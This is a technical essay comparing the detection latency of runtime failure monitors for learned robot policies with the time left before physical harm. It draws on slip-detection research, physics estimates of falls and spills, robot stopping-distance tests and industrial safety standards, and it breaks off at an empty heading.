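# Detection latency and time-to-harm in physical robot tasks

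## Detection, response and the time left before harm

Factory robots traditionally repeat fixed motions in surroundings that engineers arrange for them. A newer kind of robot runs on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into motion commands. Engineers train the network mainly on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task such as making coffee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how easily small changes in lighting, object shape or the wording of an instruction can disrupt the robot's performance. In a home or a shop, such a robot will meet some out-of-domain conditions, which are conditions that its training and validation did not cover. Developers therefore add a monitor, a program that checks the robot while it runs and raises an alarm when something appears to be going wrong.

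An alarm prevents harm only if the robot finishes reacting to it before the glass breaks or the arm reaches somebody's hand. The detection latency is the delay before the alarm, and the time-to-harm is the time available before the harm occurs.

### The policy, its monitor and its fallback

When a robot arm carries a full glass of water from one end of a kitchen counter to the other, its policy takes in the latest images at every call and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) write H for the length of the chunk and h for the number of commands the robot executes before the next call. If H is 16, h is 8 and the commands are 0.1 seconds apart, each chunk covers 1.6 seconds of motion. The arm carries out the first 0.8 seconds, which is the policy step, and then a new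 chunk replaces the rest. A vision-language-action model (VLA) works the same way but also takes a written instruction, such as "put the glass by the sink".

During a policy step, the arm follows commands based on an earlier observation of the kitchen. If someone sets a pan down in its path just after a call, the arm follows the remaining commands as if the pan weren't there.

Most monitors compute a score from what they measure and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Agia developed one that compares consecutive chunks. In the example above, the second half of each chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the next, so the two plans should agree. If one plan passes the fruit bowl on the left and the next passes it on the right, the score jumps. Two single chunks can differ by chance, so the monitor samples a batch of chunks at each call, compares the batches statistically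 and adds up the differences over the run.

Römer and colleagues use two scores and raise an alarm only if both are high over the last few calls. The first measures how unfamiliar the images are. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network with random weights on images from successful runs, and its errors grow on images unlike those. The second score rises when a batch of sampled chunks stops clustering around any clear option. A batch split between going left and right of the bowl is not a concern, because both routes are good.

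Both works set the threshold by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. Suppose the arm delivers the glass 19 times and the engineers set the threshold at the highest score from those runs. If a twentieth successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the twenty is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. Agia et al. and Römer et al. each had ten runs for a task on a real robot, and with ten runs the lowest bound from the same reasoning is 1 in 11.

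This bound applies only to successful runs under the calibration conditions. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for catching failures would require recordings of failures, which are often too dangerous or too varied to collect. The bound also does not limit how late an alarm can come, so a monitor could satisfy it even if every correct alarm came after the glass had broken.

After an alarm, the robot carries out a fallback, such as stopping, retreating, taking a new grip or handing control to a person. The fallback has to end in a safe state, in which the robot and its load cause no further harm. Stopping is often enough, but an arm that stops with the glass tilted keeps pouring water onto the counter, and an arm that stops against a trapped hand keeps pressing on it. The safe state for the glass may be upright on the counter with the gripper open, and reaching it takes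 the arm longer than stopping.

### The timeline

The clock starts at the onset, the moment from which harm will follow unless something intervenes. In the kitchen, someone puts a cast-iron pan down in front of the moving glass. Some time later the monitor raises its alarm, and after a further interval, the response time, the robot is in a safe state. Without any intervention, the glass hits the pan and breaks at the end of the time-to-harm. The monitor has done its job if

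detection latency + response time ≤ time-to-harm.

Detection latency can be negative. If the arm's successive plans start to contradict each other while the glass is still well clear of everything, an alarm then comes before the onset and adds to the time available. Sometimes it is easier to use the lead time, which is the interval from the alarm to the harm. The condition then is that the lead time must be at least as long as the response time.

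At 0.5 metres per second, the glass would reach a pan that lands 10 cm ahead of it in 200 milliseconds, so detection and stopping must both fit within that time. If the arm needs 120 milliseconds to stop, the alarm must come within the first 80, during which the glass moves 4 cm. A monitor that runs only when the robot calls the policy, every 800 milliseconds, would start its computation within that 80-millisecond window only one time in ten. At half the speed, the total time for detection and stopping doubles to 400 milliseconds. This calculation slightly underestimates the available time, because the arm covers less distance while braking than it would at full speed. The exact figure depends on the actual stopping distance of the arm and its load.

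The point of no return is the last moment at which an alarm is still useful, and it equals the time of harm minus the response time. Here it falls 80 milliseconds after the pan lands. It depends on the fallback as well as on the pan and the glass. If the arm could dodge upwards in 60 milliseconds, the point of no return would fall 140 milliseconds after the pan lands. If the only permitted fallback were to lower the glass gently to the counter, and that took 1.5 seconds, it would fall 1.3 seconds before the pan lands, and no monitor that reacts to the pan could help. Cutting 50 milliseconds from the fallback therefore gains a designer as much time as cutting 50 milliseconds from the monitor.

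### Out of domain, failing and causing harm

Developers of monitors mostly test whether alarms identify the runs in which the robot fails its task. But a robot can fail its task, be out of domain, or cause harm without the other two occurring.

If the counter is covered with a patterned cloth that appears nowhere in the training data, the arm is out of domain but may still deliver the glass. Agia tested a similar case in simulation, with two mobile robots that close a box. When he changed the box's dimensions beyond those in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that measured how far the images departed from familiar ones raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, while the monitor that compares consecutive chunks raised none in 93% of them. Stopping the robots for every unfamiliar image would therefore have interrupted every successful run.

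In the same experiment, the policy failed in 9% of runs with boxes of the ordinary dimensions, so it can fail under normal conditions. Some failures cause no damage, such as when the arm sets the glass down upright at the wrong end of the counter or stalls halfway while holding it safely. Römer and colleagues count a run as failed if the task is incomplete when the time limit expires, so a robot can fail just by being too slow.

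Agia concludes from this that erratic motion needs fast detection, because it can knock things over or create a hazard, while a robot that makes no progress does not need immediate intervention. He therefore left detecting lack of progress to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that judged video of the run and took 14.0 seconds on average to answer. A 14-second delay does little harm when an arm has stalled, but in the pan example it is seventy times the total time available.

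A robot can cause harm without failing at its task. For example, an arm might bring a glass to the right spot, in the kitchen where it trained, but pin the cook's fingers against a cupboard with its elbow on the way. If a cook also stood there during training, nothing is out of domain, and the run counts as a success under a criterion based only on the glass. An alarm in that run would count as a false positive, because the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm. Worse, if such a run were included in the calibration set, its scores would help define what is normal.

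Römer and colleagues sort their test runs into four groups by whether the robot succeeded and whether they had altered the conditions. They want scores that separate successes in altered conditions from failures in ordinary ones, which is the right comparison for predicting failure. However, they do not sort runs by harm, so even a monitor that sorted every run correctly might raise few of its alarms in time to prevent an injury.

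### The same condition in safety standards

Safety engineers were comparing response time with time to harm long before neural networks controlled robot arms. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the 2018 wording: the minimum time span from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that span. Because the interval is a minimum, an engineer who applied it to the kitchen would use the fastest movement and the closest obstacle that can occur, and an average detection time would not be enough to show that the arm is safe.

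Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, whose second edition defines process safety time as the interval between a failure in the process or its basic control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act (Primatech, *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, 2017). According to a note in the standard, this time depends only on the process, so a faster safety system does not lengthen it. Likewise, a faster monitor does not lengthen a robot's time-to-harm. The note also requires designers to allow for lag, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. A robot's load can lag too, as when water in a glass keeps sloshing after the arm has stopped. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, includes this allowance in its own definition. As quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, the interval ends at "the time by which action has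 to be completed" to prevent the hazardous event.

IEC 61511 defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. Whether it does depends on who is exposed and whether they can get away. The intervals in these standards therefore end no later than the time-to-harm, and often earlier.

The rule most similar to the inequality is in ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Its Category 2 designs have a single safety channel that separate equipment tests for faults. According to the guide to the 2015 edition by IFA, the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, designers can meet the condition on testing in either of two ways. They can test at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act, so if someone opens a guard door once an hour on average, the test must run at least every 36 seconds. Or they can test at the moment the safety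 function is needed, provided that detecting the fault and bringing the machine into a non-hazardous state together take less time than a person needs to reach the hazard. In 2015 the condition belonged to a simplified calculation method, but since the 2023 edition it has applied to Category 2 in general, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

Only the second option applies to the arm and the pan. Frequent testing works because the protection is then seldom faulty when it is needed, but the pan is both what the system must detect and the reason it must stop. IFA also warns that if tests are too infrequent, a hazardous event can happen before the next test, and the testing gives a false sense of safety. The standard offers little more than the principle for learned monitors. DGUV notes that the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for software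 that uses artificial intelligence.

Learned policies also make the start of the interval uncertain, which affects every measurement of latency. All these intervals start at a fault or failure, and engineers can date a fault exactly because they can inject it themselves. Jones and colleagues write that in the car industry the end of the interval rests on subjective judgement. They propose computing a hazard score from 0 to 100 from distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions, and agreeing on a threshold at which the hazardous event begins. With a learned policy, the cameras, the motors and the network may all be working as built, and the chunk that sends the glass towards the pan is an ordinary output. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the onset was, say, when the pan touched the counter or when the hand that held it came into the arm's path. Two people who place the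 onset 100 milliseconds apart will report latencies 100 milliseconds apart for the same alarm, which is half the budget in this example. Their figures for time-to-harm will differ by the same amount, so they will still agree on whether the alarm came in time.

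## How fast physical failures become irreversible

When a glass moves towards a pan, the time-to-harm is the distance between them divided by the glass's speed. Most other kitchen accidents depend on gravity, friction or heat, and a short formula gives a rough time for each. The estimates below assume ordinary household sizes.

| What happens | Formula | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glass slides out of the fingers | √(2s/a) | 2 cm left to slide, friction carries 60% of the weight | 0.10 s |
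| Water surges up the side of a braking glass | π√(R/1.84g) | radius 3.5 cm | 0.14 s |
| A glass falls to the floor | √(2h/g) | height 0.75 m | 0.39 s |
| A bottle tips over | √(l/g) · arccosh(θ/θ₀) | centre of mass 12 cm up | 0.5 s |
| A standing robot falls | √(l/g) · arccosh(θ/θ₀) | centre of mass 0.9 m up | 1.2 s |
| Oil on a hot hob catches fire | CΔT/P | 250 g of oil in a 1 kg steel pan | 3 min |

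### Falls, spills and fires

A glass dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g), where g is 9.81 m/s². From 0.75 metres, about table height, that takes 0.39 seconds. The formula ignores air resistance, which hardly matters over such a short distance. If the arm carries the glass only 10 cm above the counter, a fall takes just 0.14 seconds, but the glass lands at 1.4 metres per second instead of 3.8, so it is more likely to survive.

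A bottle that the gripper knocks will rock back as long as its centre of mass stays above its base. If the centre of mass is 12 cm up and the base has a radius of 3.5 cm, the bottle tips over by itself once it leans more than 16°. Here geometry fixes the onset exactly, which is rare. From then on the bottle behaves like an inverted pendulum, and its angle past the balance point grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(l/g),

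where θ₀ is the starting angle and l is the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass. For this bottle τ is 0.11 seconds. If it starts 2° past the balance point, it lies on the counter about half a second later.

The same equation describes a two-legged robot that loses its balance. With its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, τ is 0.30 seconds, and a lean of 2° grows to 60° in 1.2 seconds if the robot does nothing. The lean takes 0.7 seconds to reach 10°, so a monitor that triggers at 10° uses more than half of that time. Not all of the remaining time is usable, because the robot has to step or crouch well before it reaches 60°.

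This model treats the robot as a single mass on a rigid, weightless leg, starting at rest. It also replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, but solving the full equation changes the result by less than 0.01 seconds. A body with its mass spread evenly along its height would take about 15% longer to fall. A push that gives the centre of mass a speed of 0.3 metres per second cuts the time from 1.2 seconds to about 0.8.

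Spills can be faster than falls. When an arm carrying a glass of water brakes with deceleration a, the water surface would settle at a slope of a/g, so the water would rise by R·a/g at the front of a glass of radius R. The arm in the earlier example stops from 0.5 metres per second in 120 milliseconds, a deceleration of 4.2 m/s². In a glass of 3.5 cm radius, this would raise the water by 1.5 cm, enough to spill if the glass is filled to 1 cm below the rim. If the braking is sudden, the water can rise up to twice that far, and it peaks after half a sloshing period, or 0.14 seconds. An emergency stop can therefore cause a spill even if the monitor triggers it in time to prevent a collision.

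A pan of oil left on the heat allows far more time to react. A 1 kg steel pan with 250 g of oil takes about 1 kilojoule to heat by one degree, so if the hob delivers 1 kilowatt, the temperature rises by about one degree per second. The oil would take about three minutes to go from a frying temperature of 180 °C to 360 °C, roughly where cooking oil can ignite, and heat losses would make it take longer. The video model in Agia's experiments, which took 14 seconds to answer, would be fast enough to catch this failure.

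### How a glass slips out of a gripper

Two fingers that each press with a force N can hold a weight of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram glass of water weighs 4.9 newtons. With μ at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons, and a 20% safety margin raises this to 5.9 newtons.

If the glass is wet and μ is half as large, friction carries 60% of the weight and the glass accelerates downwards at 0.4 g. If the fingers hold it 2 cm below the rim, it slips out of them after 0.10 seconds. A bottle that weighs twice as much as expected accelerates at the same rate, because friction again carries only 60% of the weight.

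From a height of 0.75 metres, the wet glass hits the floor about 0.45 seconds after it starts to slip, but the gripper can save it only during the first 0.10 seconds, while it is still between the fingers. A tenth of a second after leaving the fingers, the glass is 9 cm below them and moving at 1.4 metres per second, almost three times as fast as the arm in the earlier example. Few arms could catch it. The deadline for a regrasp is therefore the moment the glass leaves the fingers, and measuring lead time up to the impact would add 0.35 seconds that the gripper cannot use.

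With recent tactile sensors, detecting a slip can take about as long as the slip takes to become irreversible. In *SlipSense*, Jian, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined a grid of pressure sensors with a vibration sensor in a robot's fingertips. A motorised stand pulled objects through a stationary gripper at 2 to 18 millimetres per second and recorded when they began to move. A neural network detected 76% of the slips within 23.1 milliseconds, including its own computing time. Most of the long delays came at the lowest speed, where the signals are weakest.

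These figures may not apply directly to a falling glass. After about 5 milliseconds, the wet glass is sliding faster than the test's top speed of 18 millimetres per second. That probably makes the slip easier to detect, but Jian and colleagues did not measure it. They also measured latency only from the point at which an object had moved 0.07 millimetres. The wet glass covers that distance in 6 milliseconds, but an object moving at a steady 2 millimetres per second takes 35, which is longer than the reported latency.

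The detector was then connected to a robot hand that tightened its grip after each alarm. Four people made 100 attempts to pull objects out of the hand, which held on in 95 of them. The grip force peaked about 50 milliseconds after detection. In all five failures, the detector registered the slip, but the fingers had gripped a cable near the edge of the sensor, and closing the fingers pushed the cable out.

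Together, detection and regrasp took about 73 milliseconds, which is less than the 100 available for the wet glass. But the grip must also stop a glass that is already sliding, so the way the force builds up matters as much as the latency of the sensor. If the grip force doubled only at the end of those 73 milliseconds, the glass would slide 31 millimetres and fall. If the force rose steadily over the 50 milliseconds after detection, the glass would stop after 13 millimetres. If the same rise took 150 milliseconds, the glass would fall.

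In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (Ayral, Aloui and Grossard, 2026), a detector tested on recorded signals found the start of a slip after 20.4 milliseconds on average. Stopping the object took about nine times as long, another 185 milliseconds from the moment the grip began to tighten. The object moved only 2.8 millimetres during that response because the rising force slowed it early on.

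In live trials, Ayral and colleagues had to send the sensor data to a separate computer, which delayed the response. With a load that rose to 6 newtons, the grip tightened after 220 milliseconds and the object slid 3 millimetres. With a load of 10 newtons and a different grasp, the delay was 130 milliseconds but the object slid 19 millimetres. The grasps differed too much for a direct comparison, but the trials show that a short delay does not guarantee a short slide. In both cases a motor pulled the object along a rail, so it could not fall.

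People are not much faster. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), human grip force rises about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip, through a reflex that starts in the skin of the fingertips. An object in free fall drops 27 millimetres in that time. People avoid most drops by keeping their grip force a fixed margin above the level at which the object would slip.

### Partial slip as an early warning

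As the sideways force on a soft fingertip grows, the edge of the contact area starts to slide while the centre still sticks. Engineers call this stage incipient slip. *Modeling, Simulation, and Application of Spatio-Temporal Characteristics Detection in Incipient Slip* (2025) derives how the sliding zone then spreads inwards until the whole contact moves, which is called gross slip. If a sensor detects incipient slip, the robot can tighten its grip before the object has moved noticeably.

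*A Neuromorphic Incipient Slip Detection System using Papillae Morphology* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingertip with soft pillars of different heights, so that the outer ones slip first. A robot arm pressed the fingertip against an upright acrylic plate, then slowly withdrew it until the plate slid down under its own weight. In every trial, the system detected incipient slip at least 360 milliseconds before gross slip, which would be ample time for a regrasp that takes 50 milliseconds.

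However, the arm withdrew at only 0.3 to 0.7 millimetres per second, so the contact force fell gradually. A faster change in load would leave less time between the warning and the slip. With an older fingertip, described in *A Biomimetic Tactile Fingerprint Induces Incipient Slip* (2020), gross slip followed after the sensor had withdrawn 0.6 to 1.0 millimetres beyond the point of warning. At the 0.5 millimetres per second assumed in that paper, the robot has at least 1.2 seconds to react. If the same relation held at 50 millimetres per second, that minimum would fall to 12 milliseconds.

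Some contacts may give no usable warning. *Slip detection for grasp stabilisation with a multi-fingered tactile robot hand* (2020) reports that an initial look at its hand's data showed no incipient slip. Incipient slip can be very brief, so detecting it depends on the sensor's frame rate and the fingertip's surface. Some methods also need a very firm grip. *FORTE* (2025) cites one that required 50 newtons to detect the slip of a crayon box and a sponge, which is too much for delicate objects.

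In *Robust Learning-Based Incipient Slip Detection using the PapillArray Optical Tactile Sensor*, Wang, Martinez Ulloa and colleagues (2023) tested slip detection and grip correction together on six everyday objects, including a coffee jar and a shampoo bottle. A robot lifted each object with too weak a grip, then stopped and tightened its grip when it detected incipient slip. The objects slid 2.5 millimetres on average before they were secure. In a separate test on recorded data, the average detection latency was under 10 milliseconds. That average may understate the detector's latency, because Wang and colleagues accepted alarms up to 0.3 seconds before the labelled onset to allow for labelling errors.

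None of these experiments timed a freely hanging object from its first tiny slip until it left the fingers. The 360 milliseconds is only the time from partial to full sliding under a slowly changing load, and the 0.10 seconds for the wet glass is a calculation that starts when the whole contact is already sliding.

### When the first evidence appears

How early a monitor can raise an alarm depends on when a sensor first detects a sign of trouble. If the arm has to carry an unfamiliar stemmed glass, the first camera image shows the difference several seconds before the fingers touch the glass. An alarm then comes long before any harm begins, but it may be false.

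A camera may not reveal that a handle is wet, or that an opaque bottle is full when the robot expects it to be empty. The first evidence then comes from touch, when the fingers close or the arm begins to lift. If that evidence is the slip itself, the detection latency cannot be negative, and the robot has to detect the slip and respond within the 0.10 seconds calculated above.

Römer and colleagues encountered a harmless version of this problem when a robot arm had to fold a rope into a pretzel. To provoke failures, they shifted the rope's starting position in some runs and rotated the rope about its own axis in others. The rope bends more easily in some directions than in others, so when rotated, it springs back towards its earlier shape after the robot places one end on the table.

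The shifted positions are visible in the first images, but the rotation becomes visible only after several policy steps, once one end of the rope is on the table. Of the ten failures in the test runs, eight came from shifted positions and two from rotation. In those two runs, even a perfect camera monitor could not have detected the rotation until the robot had carried out part of the task. The delay did no damage because a badly folded rope can lie on the table for as long as necessary.

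If a robot's fingers start to slip while a heavy bottle is still on the counter, they slide upwards and the bottle stays where it is, but if the grip holds just well enough to lift the bottle and fails halfway across the kitchen, the bottle falls. The robot can expose a weak grip earlier by lifting the object a few millimetres and pausing before carrying it. This would reveal most unexpected weights and wet surfaces, but not condensation that forms later or a jolt on the way.

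### Do failures leave time to act?

Many researchers who build failure monitors assume that failures develop gradually. Chen (2026) writes in *AEGIS* that a robot policy rarely fails all at once: one badly timed grasp makes the next action worse, and the errors build up until the robot cannot recover. If so, a monitor that recognises the early errors would have time to intervene.

In Chen's test on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a small network used the internal signals of a weak vision-language-action (VLA) model to estimate whether a run would fail. When the estimated risk was high, a stronger policy took over. The weak policy failed in 646 of 700 runs, and the handover rescued 10.1% of those failures. Handing over equally often without regard to risk rescued 4.6%, and handing over at random moments rescued 5.1%. So some of these failures can be detected early enough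 for a different policy to prevent them.

But these failures are incomplete tasks rather than harm, and the intervention may be too slow for a slipping glass. The stronger policy takes over only at the end of the current chunk of ten commands. At the kitchen example's 0.1 seconds per command, that could take up to a second, ten times as long as the wet glass takes to slip from the fingers.

Some tasks that seem gradual also contain an abrupt step. In one simulation by Römer and colleagues, a robot pushes two blocks across a table into matching boxes. The robot can still correct a block that has drifted off course for many policy steps. But if the block falls off the table and misses its box, the policy cannot retrieve it, and the researchers end the run.

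Jian and colleagues also describe slip as usually gradual. That fits what happens at the contact surface, but in their tests the process takes only milliseconds or fractions of a second. A monitor that runs every 800 milliseconds, as in the kitchen example, could miss everything from the first slip to the fall.

A robot usually has time to correct a mistake when something else supports the object. A rope on a table, a block far from the edge or a chair on the floor stays put when the policy errs, so the robot can pause and try again. Slow heating, as with a pan of oil, also leaves time to act. The robot has much less time when only friction or balance prevents harm, as with a glass in a gripper, a bottle on the edge of its base or a robot on two legs. Warning signs may still build up slowly beforehand, for example if a grip loosens during a long carry, but once the glass is sliding freely,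 the robot has about a tenth of a second to react.

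## Stopping time and stopping distance

An arm keeps moving for some time after its monitor raises an alarm. The stop signal has to travel from the monitor's computer to the robot's controller, the controller has to react, and the motors or brakes have to slow the arm. Until braking begins, the arm moves at full speed and may accelerate.

### From the stop signal to standstill

*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of how long a robot took to stop. The robot hung from an overhead rail and, for this test, moved only along it. It ran through a light beam at various speeds and stopped after breaking it. The beam sensor responded within 0.3 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay came from the robot.

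A robot with speed v, reaction time t and constant deceleration a stops after a distance of

v·t + v²/2a.

Szabo and colleagues fitted this curve to the stopping positions and found a reaction time of 0.113 seconds and a deceleration of 5.0 m/s². The times in the table follow from these two values.

| Speed | Measured stopping distance | Calculated stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2.6 cm | 0.15 s |
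| 0.5 m/s | 8.1 cm | 0.21 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 21.5 cm | 0.31 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 40.0 cm | 0.41 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 62.8 cm | 0.51 s |

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 70% of its stopping distance before it begins to slow. The braking distance exceeds the reaction distance only above about 1.1 metres per second. Slow robots therefore benefit more from a faster controller than from stronger brakes, and the reverse is true for fast robots.

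The NIST robot reacted slowly because its controller ran the stop command as a background task. Controllers can be faster. Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) gives an update frequency of 500 Hz for a current arm with a reach of 85 cm, so a signal that reaches the controller waits at most 2 milliseconds for the next cycle.

For collisions, stopping distance is a better measure than stopping time. In the kitchen example, the pan landed 10 cm ahead of a glass moving at 0.5 metres per second. The NIST robot would need 8.1 cm to stop, which leaves 1.9 cm, or 39 milliseconds, for detection. Comparing times alone would wrongly suggest that it could not stop before the collision, because it takes 0.21 seconds to stop and the glass would reach the pan in 0.20 seconds at full speed. The arm in the original example, which took 120 milliseconds to stop, would travel only 3 cm if it braked evenly,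 so its monitor would have 140 milliseconds rather than 80.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts power to its motors. On most robot arms, mechanical brakes then clamp the joints, and the arm can leave its planned path because nothing is steering it. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control and lose power only once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards to hold the arm in position, so it can resume quickly.

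No stop category guarantees a safe state. For its older arms, Universal Robots lists stopping data under category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the safeguard stop. Its UR7e has an enabling button that a person must hold lightly to run a program in manual mode. If they let go, the arm stops, but the power stays on and the brakes stay released, as in a category 2 stop.

Published stopping times are measured from different starting points. Universal Robots' *UR10*, a data sheet for one of the company's larger arms, defines the safety system's stopping time as running from the fault or violation until the arm is still with its brakes engaged, which includes the time the system takes to detect the problem. The NIST figures start at an external signal. Adding a monitor's latency to a figure like the UR10's may count part of the delay twice.

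### Speed, payload and reach

At constant deceleration, doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the braking distance. With the arm fully stretched, the UR7e's base joint can swing the gripper at 2.7 metres per second, and several joints together can move it at about 4. At NIST's deceleration, braking from 4 metres per second would take 0.8 seconds and 1.6 metres, almost twice the arm's reach. The UR7e may well brake harder, but the calculation shows why developers limit speed near people.

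Payload and reach affect stopping time and distance because a joint has to stop everything that turns with it. If the UR7e's 20.7 kg arm were a uniform rod swinging about its base, its moment of inertia would be 5.0 kg·m². The maximum payload of 7.5 kg at full reach adds another 5.4 kg·m², so with the same braking torque the loaded arm takes about twice as long to stop. At half the reach, the payload adds only 1.4 kg·m². Much of the real arm's weight sits near the base and hardly moves, so the payload makes an even bigger difference.

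Gravity also affects stopping, because it works against the brakes when the arm moves down and helps them when it moves up. ManualsLib's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, a page from the manual of an arm with a 6 kg payload, therefore treats a horizontal swing of the base joint separately from vertical swings of the next two joints. The manufacturer tested these category 0 stops with the arm fully stretched, moving at 180° per second and carrying the full payload.

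Other manufacturers publish curves instead of a single worst case. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* covers 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, payload and extension, following an annex of ISO 10218-1:2011, the standard for robot manufacturers. An engineer who programs a fixed motion can look up the values that fit it. But a learned policy may extend the arm at any time or pick up a heavier bottle than expected, so only the figures for 100% are safe to use unless separate software limits its speed and reach.

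### How far away a person must be

Factories have long turned stopping times into distances. If a worker walks through a light curtain towards a machine, the machine must stop before the worker reaches it. ISO 13855 specifies how far from the danger the light curtain has to be. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

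S = K·T + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance between the point where a person triggers the safeguard and the hazard zone. It must be at least 100 mm.
- K is the speed of approach, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a moving hand or arm. If the higher value gives more than 500 mm, engineers may recalculate with 1.6, but the result must not fall below 500 mm.
- T is the overall response time. Engineers can measure it ten times and take the highest value, or add up the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.
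- D_DS is the distance that a hand or arm can reach past the safeguard before triggering it.
- Z covers the particular application, including measurement errors and brakes that weaken.

T in this formula covers part of the detection latency as well as the response time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines T as the time from when the sensing function is triggered until the machine has achieved "the intended risk reduction". A light curtain triggers as soon as something interrupts the beam. With a camera, a person may be in view for a while before the software recognises them, and a designer has to include that delay too.

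DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes a camera system above an industrial robot that monitors a cylindrical zone around it. The system and the robot together take 0.3 seconds to respond, during which a person walks 48 cm. If the system can reliably detect only objects at least 70 mm thick, a whole outstretched arm might reach into the zone undetected, which adds 85 cm. Another 5 cm covers errors in the measured position, and 7 cm covers how far an object must enter the zone before the system detects it, for a total of 1.45 metres.

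With a system that detects objects of 55 mm, only the forearm and hand can reach in undetected, and the distance falls to 97 cm. The finer sensor shortens the distance by 48 cm, as much as an instant response from the camera and robot would. A designer who is short of space should therefore consider the sensor's resolution as well as its speed.

### When the robot also moves

In DGUV's example, the hazard zone includes everywhere the robot can reach, so the robot's exact position does not matter. If people and robots share a space, the robot may move towards the person. One way to protect people there is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops when they get too close. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (2023) explains that the system updates the required distance after every movement,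 and that an unnecessarily long distance slows the work.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, already defined this method. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, later added detailed guidance. Szabo and colleagues belonged to the team that prepared the guidance on this method, and give the proposed formula as

S = K_H·(T_R + T_B) + K_R·T_R + B + C.

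K_H and K_R are the speeds of the human and the robot. T_R is the reaction time, measured from the person's approach to the stop command. T_B is the braking time, and B is the braking distance. C allows for the size of the person and the robot and for errors in their positions. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) later gave guidance on the formula in the finished specification.

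Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The robot's reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and it then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person walks 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot moves 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, so the required distance is 0.89 metres plus C.

If the reaction time is instead 0.454 seconds, a figure from a learned monitor discussed later, the person walks 1.21 metres, and the robot moves 0.45 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. This brings the distance to 1.81 metres. Adding the allowances for reach and position from DGUV's example with the 70 mm sensor increases it to 2.78 metres, and few kitchens have that much room.

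During the reaction time, the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so every extra 100 milliseconds adds 26 cm to the distance needed. Better brakes cannot make up for this delay. Even if the robot could stop instantly, it would need 1.18 metres with the slower monitor, which is more than it needs with the faster monitor and ordinary brakes.

A lower speed helps more. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, the required distance with the slower monitor is 0.97 metres, only 8 cm more than with the faster one at full speed. However, each movement takes four times as long. The distance can't fall below 0.73 metres, even for a stationary robot, because the person walks that far before the robot reacts.

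The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a similar formula for moving hazards. According to Pilz, it adds a term for the hazard's own movement:

S_M = v₀·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t².

Here v₀ is the initial speed, d is the deceleration, t_m is the braking time, a is the acceleration the robot might still have when the person appears, and t is the response time of the safety controls. If the robot does not accelerate, the result for the first case is again 0.89 metres.

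If the robot accelerates during the delay, the last term adds a distance that grows with the square of the delay. At 2 m/s², it adds 1 cm for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 21 cm for 0.454 seconds. After the longer delay, the robot would be moving at 1.9 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, so it would also need more time to brake. This matters for learned policies because they may speed up whenever a new action chunk begins.

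### The move to ISO 10218-2

In 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the new edition incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring, and The Robot Report also describes the two as consolidated. However, ISO (2025) presents the new edition as a complement to ISO/TS 15066, so the older document still exists. In *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Universal Robots says it expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

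Designers now start with ISO 10218-2 for the requirements for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops, and another on minimum distances. ISO 13855 also defines "speed and separation control", in which the machine can change its speed or path to keep its distance, whereas the draft that NIST tested allowed only a stop.

### What happened in NIST's test

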